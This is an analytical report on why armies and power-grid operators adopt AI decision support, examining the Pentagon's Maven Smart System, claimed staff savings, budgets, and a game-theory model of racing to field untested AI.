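# Why militaries and critical-infrastructure operators adopt AI for decision-making

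## What does it mean to adopt AI for military and infrastructure decisions?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse, predict or recommend, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Armies use such systems to search video, pick out possible targets and compare plans. Power grid operators use or test them to forecast demand and suggest ways to relieve overloaded lines. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2024, compares the military versions to navigation apps, which propose a route but let the driver choose whether to take it.

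Organisations usually cite speed, savings or fewer mistakes as reasons for their interest in AI. It is hard to judge whether those reasons actually motivated them without knowing how they make their decisions internally.

### From sensor to strike

A targeting cell is the military team that finds, checks and prioritises targets and passes them on for approval. Much of its work concerns targets that planners have known about for weeks. The cell has the least time when a target turns up unexpectedly, such as when a drone's camera picks up a truck that might carry a rocket launcher. For these cases, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

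1. **Find.** Analysts decide whether the truck deserves attention. They may mark it for quick action, hand it to the planners of later strikes, rule it out and perhaps put it on the no-strike list, or keep watching because they cannot tell.
2. **Fix.** The cell points more sensors at the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. Staff also estimate how long it will stay exposed.
3. **Track.** Sensors follow the truck. If they lose it, the cell has to fix its position again, and sometimes has to find it again.
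4. **Target.** Operations staff check that the truck fits the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. They match a weapon to it, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and present options. A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or refuses.
5. **Engage.** The order goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it. Checks on the truck's identity continue during the attack.
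6. **Assess.** Analysts look for the impact and make a first estimate of the damage. After a confirmed miss, the commander may authorise another attack.

The steps can overlap. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out the whole sequence, with a much shorter approval process. But where civilians might die, the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow anyone to make the decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the likely harm exceeds set criteria, the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president.

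### Losing a power line

The grid example comes from *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a US national laboratory's account of how control rooms work. In a training model of a grid, three parallel lines run between Seattle and Renton, and the third is out of service. When a line on a real grid fails suddenly, a protective relay (an automatic switch) normally disconnects it before anyone in the control room can react, and the operator's work begins after that.

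The displays show the two remaining lines each carrying nearly 70% of their thermal limit, the load above which a line overheats. Nothing is overloaded yet, but the operator worries that one of the two lines will fail. The other would then have to carry both loads, nearly 140% of its limit. Its relay would disconnect it, other lines would pick up the load, and the failures could spread into a blackout.

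The operator does this sum in their head and then checks it with contingency analysis software, which takes a model of the current grid, removes one piece of equipment at a time and recalculates the flows. Here it gives an overload of 34.8%, close to the operator's estimate of 40%. North American rules require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities run one every five minutes. For a region as large as the western United States, a single run may cover more than 9,000 possible failures.

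Next the operator looks for a remedy, starting with the cheapest. Switching lines or voltage equipment in or out costs nothing, changing the output of power stations costs money, and cutting off customers is the last resort. For an overload like this one, the usual remedy is to bring power in by another route or generate more at the receiving end. The operator tests the plan against the current state of the grid and other possible failures, then submits it to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a whole region. For the most serious violations, the operator has 15 to 30 minutes to do all of this. The operator then sends commands by telephone to field crews or through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as substations, pumps and turbines.

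Anderson and colleagues stress that experienced operators normally recognise a pattern, think of one action and imagine its result, rather than comparing a list of options. They consider another action only if the first looks inadequate. The psychologist Gary Klein first described this way of deciding in firefighters. The laboratory's researchers warn that software built on a different logic will probably go unused.

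### Where AI can enter

AI can take over parts of either process, and the parts differ in how much they leave to people.

| Role of the AI | In the targeting cell | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Pick vehicles out of video; flag anything that departs from the normal pattern | Flag the situations that need an operator's attention |
| Predict | Estimate a weapon's effect and the likely civilian harm | Estimate flows and voltages after a possible failure |
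| Recommend | Pair a weapon with a target; propose a plan | Propose a switching action or a change in generation |
| Act | Select and attack a target with no human intervention | Adjust equipment after a fault |

The first three roles are decision support. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how this works for a grid dispatcher. The software flags a problem and recommends an action, with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher accepts the recommendation, asks for more information or looks for an alternative. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI tools of this kind in a grid control room. GridOptions leaves full control with the operator.

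An autonomous system acts on the power grid without waiting for a dispatcher to decide. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) describes software that responds to a fault on one line by changing how readily other lines carry current. Researchers have shown this only in simulation, on a simplified model of the British grid. The military counterpart is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

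Autonomy and AI are separate properties, though. The protective relay acts alone but contains no AI. It follows a fixed rule, so engineers can state in advance when it will trip. Many older decision aids also follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. Machine-learning systems derive rules from examples. They can handle problems that nobody knows how to write rules for, but users find their behavior harder to predict and explain.

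The boundary between recommending and acting is also less clear than the table suggests. The ICRC report describes a hypothetical chain in which one system identifies a threat, a second uses that output to plan an attack, and a third chooses the weapon. The chain counts as decision support because a person still approves the result. Yet that person may be unable to check each system's judgement, and can only approve or reject the combined result.

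Models also differ in how many tasks they can do. An image classifier is a narrow model that sorts pictures into categories, and testers can measure how often it gets them right. Large language models are general models that work with almost any kind of text, and developers can connect them to other software. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes demonstrations of military assistants that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to remotely piloted vehicles, all through one conversation. *RestoreBench* (2026) tests whether language models can repair a power-grid simulation that has failed to reach a solution. In one arrangement, the first model diagnoses the problem and proposes a manoeuvre. A second model can run up to eight diagnostic checks before it selects a manoeuvre, and it previews the effect on a separate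 copy of the grid.

General models can handle many kinds of tasks, which makes them attractive but also hard to test. Probasco and colleagues argue that users will give a general-purpose assistant tasks nobody has tested it on, partly because talking to it feels like talking to a colleague.

### Adoption, trust and understanding

Adoption means bringing a system into routine use. Buying it, testing it and relying on its output are different things. Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s, but in 2024 Anderson and colleagues could point to few if any in utility control rooms. People can also adopt a tool that their organisation never bought.

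In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) distinguishes four ways that militaries come to use AI. Senior officials may sponsor a programme, as they did with Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to detect objects in video. Units may try out tools during exercises. Developers may keep changing an approved system while troops use it in combat, as happened with Ukraine's Delta software. In what Kreps calls "shadow" adoption, units pick up commercial or open-source tools, perhaps a language model for drafting intelligence summaries, without going through formal channels.

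A driver is a pressure, incentive or belief that makes an organisation more likely to adopt AI. Individual users show automation bias when they rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's advice even though following it would give better results.

Anderson and colleagues report that grid operators are sceptical of new technology and may reject new tools. A rejection alone doesn't show whether the operator made a mistake, because it is sensible to reject a tool that is worse than one's own judgement. Finding out requires comparing how well the operator and the tool perform on the same task.

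Interpretability and explanation are also easy to confuse. Interpretability is the degree to which people can correctly work out how a model reached its output. An explanation is what the system shows users as the reason for that output, such as a highlighted patch of an image or a language model's chain of thought (the step-by-step text it writes before its answer). The explanation may not match how the model produced the output. An analyst who reads that a truck "resembles a launcher because of its long rear frame" has an explanation, but cannot tell from the sentence whether the frame influenced the classification.

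"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each machine recommendation before it takes effect. Tjhay's dispatcher is in the loop, whereas a relay trips without anyone's approval. The term applies regardless of how much time, information or freedom to refuse the person has.

### How to tell why an organisation adopted AI

Researchers cannot observe motives directly, so they infer them from several kinds of evidence. Strategy documents are the easiest to find. Probasco and colleagues collected statements from several powers. The Pentagon promised leaders "better decisions faster", and Japan aimed to use AI to speed up decision-making by 2027. An Australian paper warned that adversaries who adopted AI would probably shorten their decision cycles, and a Russian text referred to removing the influence of the human factor altogether. Grid operators also publish their reasons. *Artificial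 Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, the company that runs the Texas grid, presents AI as a way to make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments.

These documents record what an organisation is willing to state in public. Organisations write them for legislators, regulators, allies and rivals, and choose reasons that those readers will accept. They may also come up with the reasons after the decision. A utility might take an AI forecasting tool because its existing supplier included it in an upgrade, and later describe the tool as part of a reliability strategy. Papers written before the decision, especially those that record alternatives and objections, are therefore better evidence of why it was made than a strategy published afterwards.

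Budgets are harder to embellish, since money spent on AI can't be spent on something else. But they show only that an organization bought AI, not why it did or whether it uses it. Headline figures can also mislead. Kreps mentions Pentagon contracts of "up to" $200 million with firms including OpenAI and Google, but that is a ceiling, and the Pentagon could end up paying far less. Shadow adoption may not appear in a budget at all.

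Surveys can reach many organisations and allow comparison between, for example, large and small utilities. The answers depend on the wording, on who replies and on whether a manager wants to look modern. It also matters who paid for the survey, because vendors commission or promote research that helps them sell, and a survey of "readiness for AI" can work as an advertisement. GE Vernova, which sells grid software, promotes an analyst firm's paper on the value of AI in control rooms on a web page titled *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room*. The same page calls AI "the way of the future for grids". The paper's claims could be true, but they need independent support.

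Interviews reveal more about how a decision was actually made, including the quarrels and accidents that official papers leave out. Holland Michel relied partly on interviews for the ICRC report, and some of the interviewees were anonymous. Anonymity encourages people to speak frankly but makes their accounts harder to check. People also misremember why they chose something, or make their reasons sound neater than they were, and those who agree to talk may not be typical.

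Experiments provide the best evidence of what causes adoption. A researcher could give two groups of officers the same description of an AI system, tell only one group that a rival already has it, and compare the share of each group that would approve it. Any difference beyond chance would come from the news about the rival. But the officers' choice is hypothetical, with no budget or career at stake, and real procurement passes through committees, contractors and legislatures.

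No single source establishes why an organisation adopts AI, so it helps to ask what each of the four suspected drivers would lead it to do. If armies and utilities adopt AI to save staff and money, their plans should give figures for posts or hours, and later accounts should show savings or at least attempts to find them. If rivalry and the need for speed drive adoption, it should speed up after a competitor advances, even where testing is incomplete.

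Distrust of human judgement is a third reason to adopt AI. The ICRC report lists correcting cognitive biases and offsetting fatigue and stress among the perceived benefits of decision support. An organisation that adopts AI for this reason would probably use it where its own records show human error, and might make it harder for staff to overrule the system.

The last driver, the belief that operators can follow a model's reasoning, differs from the others because it removes an objection to buying a system rather than giving a reason to buy one. A commander who wants speed but fears an opaque system may adopt it once it displays reasons for its outputs. If this belief affects adoption, we would expect buyers to ask for explanations and reject systems that cannot provide them, even fast and accurate ones.

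## Do armies adopt AI to save staff and money?

Armies collect far more images and signals than their staff can examine, and AI helps them examine more. There is much less evidence that it saves them money. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for finding targets and organising strikes. Its supporters say it lets a handful of soldiers do the work of thousands, but its budget has risen steeply.

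### More video than anyone could watch

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones carried more cameras than the military's trained analysts could watch. Some drones filmed around the clock, and nobody looked at the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, illustrates the scale with a commercial example. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites took in a single day.

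Analysts also lost time gathering material. Drone video, radar and intercepted signals sat in separate systems with incompatible formats, and staff sometimes worked from printouts collected at different terminals. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. These are recollections by two of Maven's advocates, not measurements, but any army with drones would recognise the shortage of labour they describe.

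*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. The project began with a $120,000 demonstration in which a start-up's model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared in drone video. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

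The team met that deadline in Somalia, but the special forces who received the software soon disconnected it. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explained that the model judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and that it marked everything it recognised. Opinion began to shift after the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed.

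Google, an early partner in Maven, left after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built a platform that showed Maven's detections alongside other intelligence, and this became the Maven Smart System. The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing it for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps was using it to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

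### From detection to strike order

In the earlier example of the truck that might carry a rocket launcher, Maven first puts the drone's video on one map with whatever else the military has on that place. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had a version that drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An analyst can switch from the video to a radar image of the same spot without opening another program.

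Computer-vision models then search the imagery and draw yellow boxes around potential targets. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places on the no-strike list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The analyst confirms or corrects the label.

If the truck becomes a target, a recommendation algorithm lists the aircraft, artillery or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator compares the options and picks one. Maven sends the request up the chain of command for approval, sends the order to the unit that will fire, and later stores the damage assessment.

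Combining data from separate systems saves staff from searching each one, marking objects in footage saves them from watching empty stretches, and routing requests digitally saves them from making telephone calls and retyping. Only the object detection and the weapon ranking need AI in any strong sense, so much of the saving may come from joining up databases, which an army could do without machine learning.

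Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in the targeting cycle where a human took part. With Maven, computers replaced the human at three of those points, and the human only supervised at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

Language models came later. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. Claude has powered Maven's language functions, though Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out. Users can question an assistant in ordinary English, have it analyse documents they upload, or ask it for possible courses of action. According to a former Maven technology chief, the models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time, such as where a type of vehicle tends to gather. Another tool helps staff work through the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

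An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures but does not describe any test that supports them.

### Did 20 people replace 2,000?

The most quoted evidence of a staff saving comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examined how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Scarlet Dragon begins with simple simulations and ends with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. The research team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and also watched one exercise.

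Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell is widely considered the most efficient in US military history and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Taken at face value, the comparison means the corps needed about 1% as many staff to perform as well.

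The study does not define "performance" here, which could mean the number of targets in an hour, the time from detection to strike, or the share of strikes that hit the right target. The sentence also has no source note. The corps was a formal partner in the research, shared data from Maven and gave the team access to its training events. Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel responsible for adapting Maven to artillery, gave several interviews. That access made the study possible, but it also means much of the information came from people whose project looks good in the comparison.

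The larger problem is that Probasco's figure of 2,000 probably counts the people who ran the whole air war. It is close to a figure in the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, which lists 1,966 people at the coalition's air operations centre on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. The U.S. Air Force's *CFACC provides guidance for coalition air campaign* calls the centre the central nervous system of all air and space operations in the invasion. Coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties in the 30 days that the summary covers, including refuelling and transport flights.

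The cell itself was small. Orban, in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the time, describes a "25-person team".

| | Iraq 2003, urgent-target cell | Iraq 2003, whole air operations centre | 18th Airborne Corps with Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 1,966 | About 20 |
| Work | Identify urgent targets, choose a response, direct forces to them | Run the coalition's air and space operations | Find and prioritise targets, assign them to firing units |
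| Setting | War | War | Exercises |

Comparing only the two cells reduces the staff saving from 99% to 20%. That figure understates Maven's effect if the 25 people in the centre's cell relied heavily on its other staff. They did rely on them to some extent, working with other planners before any attack went ahead. But the corps also had help, since at least 21 companies took part in developing Maven and Palantir engineers worked beside the soldiers. A fair comparison would count supporting staff on both sides or on neither, and the published figures don't allow that.

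The tasks differed too. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how the 2003 team had to estimate the danger to civilians and choose weapons that would reduce it. The team also kept track of friendly troops so that aircraft would not bomb them. The centre carried out 156 missions against leaders, suspected weapons of mass destruction and terrorists, and another 686 against mobile or otherwise important targets, or about 28 missions a day in total. An exercise can imitate such work, but without an enemy trying to hide in a real city.

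The older cell already had targeting software that brought up satellite photographs, maps and lists of available aircraft in a few clicks, and one officer recalled getting support to special forces within two or three minutes. Twenty years later the corps had many more satellites to draw on and better networks, and some of its gain would have come from those even without AI.

The corps's work for Ukraine is better evidence that Maven raises output, because the war was real and the daily totals were far above 28. But after the corps passed on a location, the Ukrainians still had to decide whether to attack it and then carry out the attack. Maven probably saves analysts a good deal of time, but the hundredfold figure does not reliably measure how much.

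### What it took to get Maven into use

A shortage of analysts is not enough to get software used. The special forces in Somalia had video to screen but still unplugged Maven. Soldiers in the corps doubted at first that AI would help artillery, and Probasco attributes the change largely to how the Pentagon and the corps organised the work.

Maven's senior sponsors included Work, who gave the project money and political cover, and General Michael Kurilla, who adopted it as commander of the corps and later championed it at Central Command. Kurilla judged the team by how efficiently it handled targets, so the team was free to change the software when a planned feature proved useless. Cukor and O'Callaghan understood military operations, AI and the Pentagon's purchasing rules, a combination Probasco considers essential.

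The contracts were flexible. About 70% of the funding came through a broad agency announcement, an open call for research proposals that let O'Callaghan set goals instead of detailed specifications. The team could hire two companies for the same task, compare the results and drop one. Developers delivered new versions in 90-day cycles timed to exercises, so soldiers saw bad features fail within months. When changes in the weather made the detection models less accurate, soldiers told the developers, who adjusted the models.

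These arrangements also hid part of the cost. Some companies started work before they had a contract, spent their own research money on improvements or took part at a loss. Manson also heard that Palantir made little money from Maven at first. In those years, the Pentagon therefore paid less than the system cost to build, and companies that accept losses to win a customer usually hope to earn the money back later.

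Shifting Maven from intelligence analysis to artillery also took money from the Pentagon intelligence staff's plans for the project. Any estimate of the savings would have to account for what happened to that work.

### The bill

The Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, citing expected demand. Budget figures are a better guide to the Pentagon's plans than a contract ceiling, and DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) gives them for the programme that pays for Maven licences, engineering and cloud computing.

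| Fiscal year | Planned or requested spending |
|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million |
| 2026 | More than $240 million |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion |
| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion a year |

Over $1.5 billion of the 2027 request is for wider access to Maven. CSIS cites a total of $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a companion system that helps senior commanders allocate weapons across the services. Congress can cut these requests. Officials attribute the jump to Maven's move from a quickly fielded product to a permanent programme, so part of the increase may replace money that previously came from other accounts.

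If a military post costs $150,000 a year, a figure assumed only for illustration, the Pentagon would have to cut 10,000 posts to recover $1.5 billion in access spending within a year. The budget justifications that DefenseScoop quotes cover access, integration and testing, and don't mention posts. The Pentagon does want to bring its command software together on one screen, and retiring some of the older systems might save money, but it hasn't published an estimate of the savings.

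The Pentagon has to pay for computing as well as licences. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department needs its own secure data centres because it can't train models on classified data in commercial ones. He called this computing "very expensive" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon is asking Congress for a separate programme to pay for it.

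No public audit shows whether Maven saves money overall. The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* was finished in February 2026, but it is classified. Its public entry lists $0 in questioned costs and $0 in funds that could be put to better use. Those figures cover money that auditors challenge or want redirected, so they don't measure savings. A 2022 inspector general's report praised how the team managed its contracts, but that doesn't show whether Maven paid for itself.

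*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon. It covers how agencies buy AI, what difficulties they meet and whether they share lessons, but not whether the purchases saved money. Officials told GAO that they found AI-related costs hard to understand. Outsiders know even less about costs, because the government reportedly classifies much of Palantir's pricing information, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*.

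Auditors could settle the question by comparing the full cost of the same volume of targeting work before and after Maven, including contractors, computing and training. They would also have to find out where the freed analysts went, because if those analysts moved to other tasks, the army gained capacity but saved no wages.

The main official reason for keeping Maven also doesn't include savings. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that it become a permanent programme with stable funding. The order's aim, quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, is to help US forces "detect, deter, and dominate" their adversaries. Feinberg did cite "efficiencies" in August, in a one-page memo directing up to $243.9 million to other Palantir services, but the benefit he described was a better understanding of delays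 in munitions production, and he put no dollar value on it.

### Cheaper decisions, more strikes

Maven may well lower the cost of each targeting decision while total spending rises. Suppose a cell has 20 people who each work ten hours a day, and each possible target takes two hours of one person's time. The cell can handle 100 targets a day. If software cuts the time per target to 12 minutes, the army could handle the same 100 with two people and reassign the other 18, or keep all 20 and handle 1,000.

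The second choice saves no wages and adds other costs, since more approved targets require more bombs, flying hours and damage assessments. Economists call this a rebound effect. When something becomes cheaper to do, people may do so much more of it that total spending rises. This is most likely where there is a backlog, as there was with the unwatched drone footage. If an army were limited instead by its supply of missiles or worthwhile targets, faster analysis would leave staff idle and the army could shrink the cell.

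The Army's stated goals suggest that it wants AI to increase output rather than to do the same work with fewer people. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to hit or dismiss. Kraus also raises the possibility that efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes.

The war with Iran in 2026 is the largest test so far. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Stanley put the total at 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first-day figure a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which would be a very large rebound if correct.

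But CSIS does not show how it arrived at the older limit, which would be about 100 targets a day. In 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force, coalition forces struck roughly 19,900 aim points in 30 days, or about 660 a day. An aim point is the exact spot a weapon should hit, and a large building can have several, so a count of aim points isn't a count of targets. Still, nearly four-fifths of those aim points came from attacks on ground forces, where the target may be a single vehicle, so a limit of 100 targets a day seems too low.

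The number of targets struck on the first day of a war is also a poor measure of what software contributes, because planners can prepare targets for weeks beforehand and commanders can mass aircraft and missiles for the opening attack. In Iran, the average fell to about 320 targets a day after the first day. Manson, who reported that US forces were using Maven in the campaign, cautioned Hendrix that the opening total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Central Command does credit AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. Maven could have made the pace easier to sustain even if commanders chose that pace for other reasons.

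Mazol said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and linked the increase to the war. Stanley said at the same conference that after 13,000 targets in 38 days, the Pentagon had to ask whether its supply chains could support fighting like that for months or years.

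## Does fear of falling behind rivals push armies to adopt AI?

The Pentagon calls military AI a race and has ordered its staff to field new models quickly so that the United States stays ahead. China's government wrote in 2017 that it wanted to move first. Rivalry probably motivates both, but ordering people to hurry doesn't guarantee adoption. The companies that sell AI and the politicians who sponsor it have their own reasons to want it adopted quickly.

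### Why the slower side might lose

If two armies are hunting each other's rocket launchers, and one takes ten minutes to get from detection to strike while the other takes an hour, the slower army loses many of its launchers before it can fire them. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, expects pressure of this kind. He said US forces must assume that they will be "hunted by autonomous systems" and tracked in real time (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

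If the slower side loses, time spent on testing looks dangerous. A state that spends a year checking its software may face a rival that skipped the checks. Each state then has a reason to field AI before it has finished testing, even if both would prefer that neither did.

A 2021 report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, draws a parallel between AI and the industrial revolution. In 1790 Europe and India each accounted for about a quarter of the world's manufacturing, and China for about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. These figures show how much a country can lose by missing a technology for a century, but not that a few more months of testing would do comparable harm.

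### The race as a game

Suppose two states each choose between testing an AI system fully and fielding it early. The table shows one state's result for each combination of choices, and the rival faces the same table. Higher numbers are better, and all the numbers are illustrative. The letter c is the expected damage from accidents with the untested system, calculated as the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do.

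| | Rival tests first | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 3 | 1 |
| Field early | 4 − c | 2 − c |

If the rival tests, a state does better by fielding early when 4 − c is more than 3. If the rival fields early, the state does better by also fielding early when 2 − c is more than 1. Both conditions hold when c is below 1, so whatever the rival does, a state gains by fielding early when c is below 1 and by testing when c is above 1.

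If c = 0.5, both states field early and each gets 1.5, although each would get 3 if both tested. Neither switches to testing alone, because it would then get only 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c = 1.5, both states test and each gets 3, because a state that fielded early while the other tested would get only 2.5.

When c is low, both states would be better off if they agreed to test, but each would need to check that the other was keeping the agreement. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office until 2024, doubts that states could do this for nuclear forces. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he argued that states won't let outsiders inspect the software in those systems. They might be just as unwilling to let outsiders inspect their targeting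 software.

States can act only on their own estimate of c, the expected damage from an accident. Suppose an untested system has a 30% chance of causing an accident with damage of 5. Then c is 1.5, and testing is the better choice. But officials who think their operators understand the model may expect them to catch two-thirds of its dangerous errors in time. They will then estimate the chance of an accident at 10% and c at 0.5, and field the system early. If both states do this and their operators catch none of the errors, each gets a payoff of 0.5 instead of 3.

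A mistake by one state also hurts the other. If only one underestimates c, it fields early and gets 2.5, while its careful rival gets 1. The rival wouldn't gain by fielding early too, since that would lower its own result to 0.5.

Some officials may be more prone to this error than others. Horowitz described research with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust algorithms, people who knew a little were the most likely to trust them too much, and people who knew more judged them better. A short training course could therefore lower an official's estimate of c without making the system safer.

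Haste alone doesn't show whether a state fears falling behind or wants to get ahead. In the table, fielding early brings a gain of 1, before accounting for accidents, whether or not the rival tests. So a state that puts c below 1 would field early even if it knew its rival was waiting.

The size of that gain also sets the threshold. If a head start were worth only 0.4, because rivals could copy the system within weeks, fielding early would make sense only when c was below 0.4. The game also assumes that accidents harm only the state that caused them. If a faulty system could start a war, the rival would suffer part of the harm, and a state that ignored that part would field the system too early.

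### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's current AI strategy in a memo dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force, which means adding AI to existing routines and also redesigning work as if today's AI had existed when people first planned it.

Hegseth wrote under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, though Hegseth doesn't define the word. In the game's terms, he is claiming that c is smaller than the gain from fielding early, but the memo includes no estimate of either.

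Hegseth set a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from an act of Congress. The memo's list of possible "blockers" includes testing, certification, contracting and hiring. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

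Planners who leave AI out of an exercise also risk losing money for that exercise, because the memo orders a funding review of exercises that don't use AI meaningfully.

The 30-day clock starts when a company releases a model, not when a rival army fields one. The memo mentions adversaries but names no rival country, and it says American companies set the pace of the race. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports similar reasoning from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, about why the department now buys from several AI companies. He said a sole supplier might turn out to be one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". A bank or an airline could have the same concern without facing a military rival.

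If rivalry determined how quickly armies adopt AI, adoption should speed up after a competitor advances. Hegseth's memo doesn't cite any such advance, though its classified annexes might.

The memo also launched seven "pace-setting projects" and gave each six months to show initial results with the units or offices that would use it. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry wrote in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon had missed the July deadline and said nothing about the projects' status.

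Some of the seven projects had begun by May, when an official described their progress in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). GenAI.mil, a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models, was already running. The Pentagon had only recently asked companies for proposals for Swarm Forge, a project to find new ways of fighting with AI. On 25 June it announced the launch of Agent Network, which is meant to help commanders analyse data and choose between courses of action, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Announcing a project doesn't show that its users can do something new with it.

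New models also reached staff slowly. When the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said other companies' models would soon follow. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The portal offered no way to build AI agents or connect a model to an email inbox.

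### What other governments say

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) collects several governments' reasons for pursuing AI. China's 2017 national AI strategy called the technology a "major strategic opportunity" and proposed to "build China's first mover advantage". Hegseth used similar language eight years later, but the Chinese strategy aimed at leadership in AI as a whole, not only in weapons. France's 2017 defence review treated AI as critical to keeping its "operational superiority".

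A country short of people would have reason to want AI even if none of its rivals had it. Mick Ryan, an Australian general, argued that AI and robotics could help a country make up for a small population. Horowitz expects the same motive wherever labour is expensive and recruits are scarce, and cites Israel as a classic case of an economy with more capital than labour.

Horowitz also suggests that autocrats are attracted to software that reduces the number of officers they depend on, because they distrust their own people. Governments are unlikely to publish such a motive. In the 2026 interview, Horowitz pointed to Xi Jinping's tightening grip on the Chinese military. That shows that Xi wants control, but not that China adopts AI to get it. Horowitz acknowledged that leaders who want control also have a reason not to hand decisions to a machine. In 2024 China agreed with the United States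 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

Most of these statements date from 2017 and 2018, before language models were of much military use, so the idea of a race predates the products that armies are now hurrying to buy.

### Money and organisation

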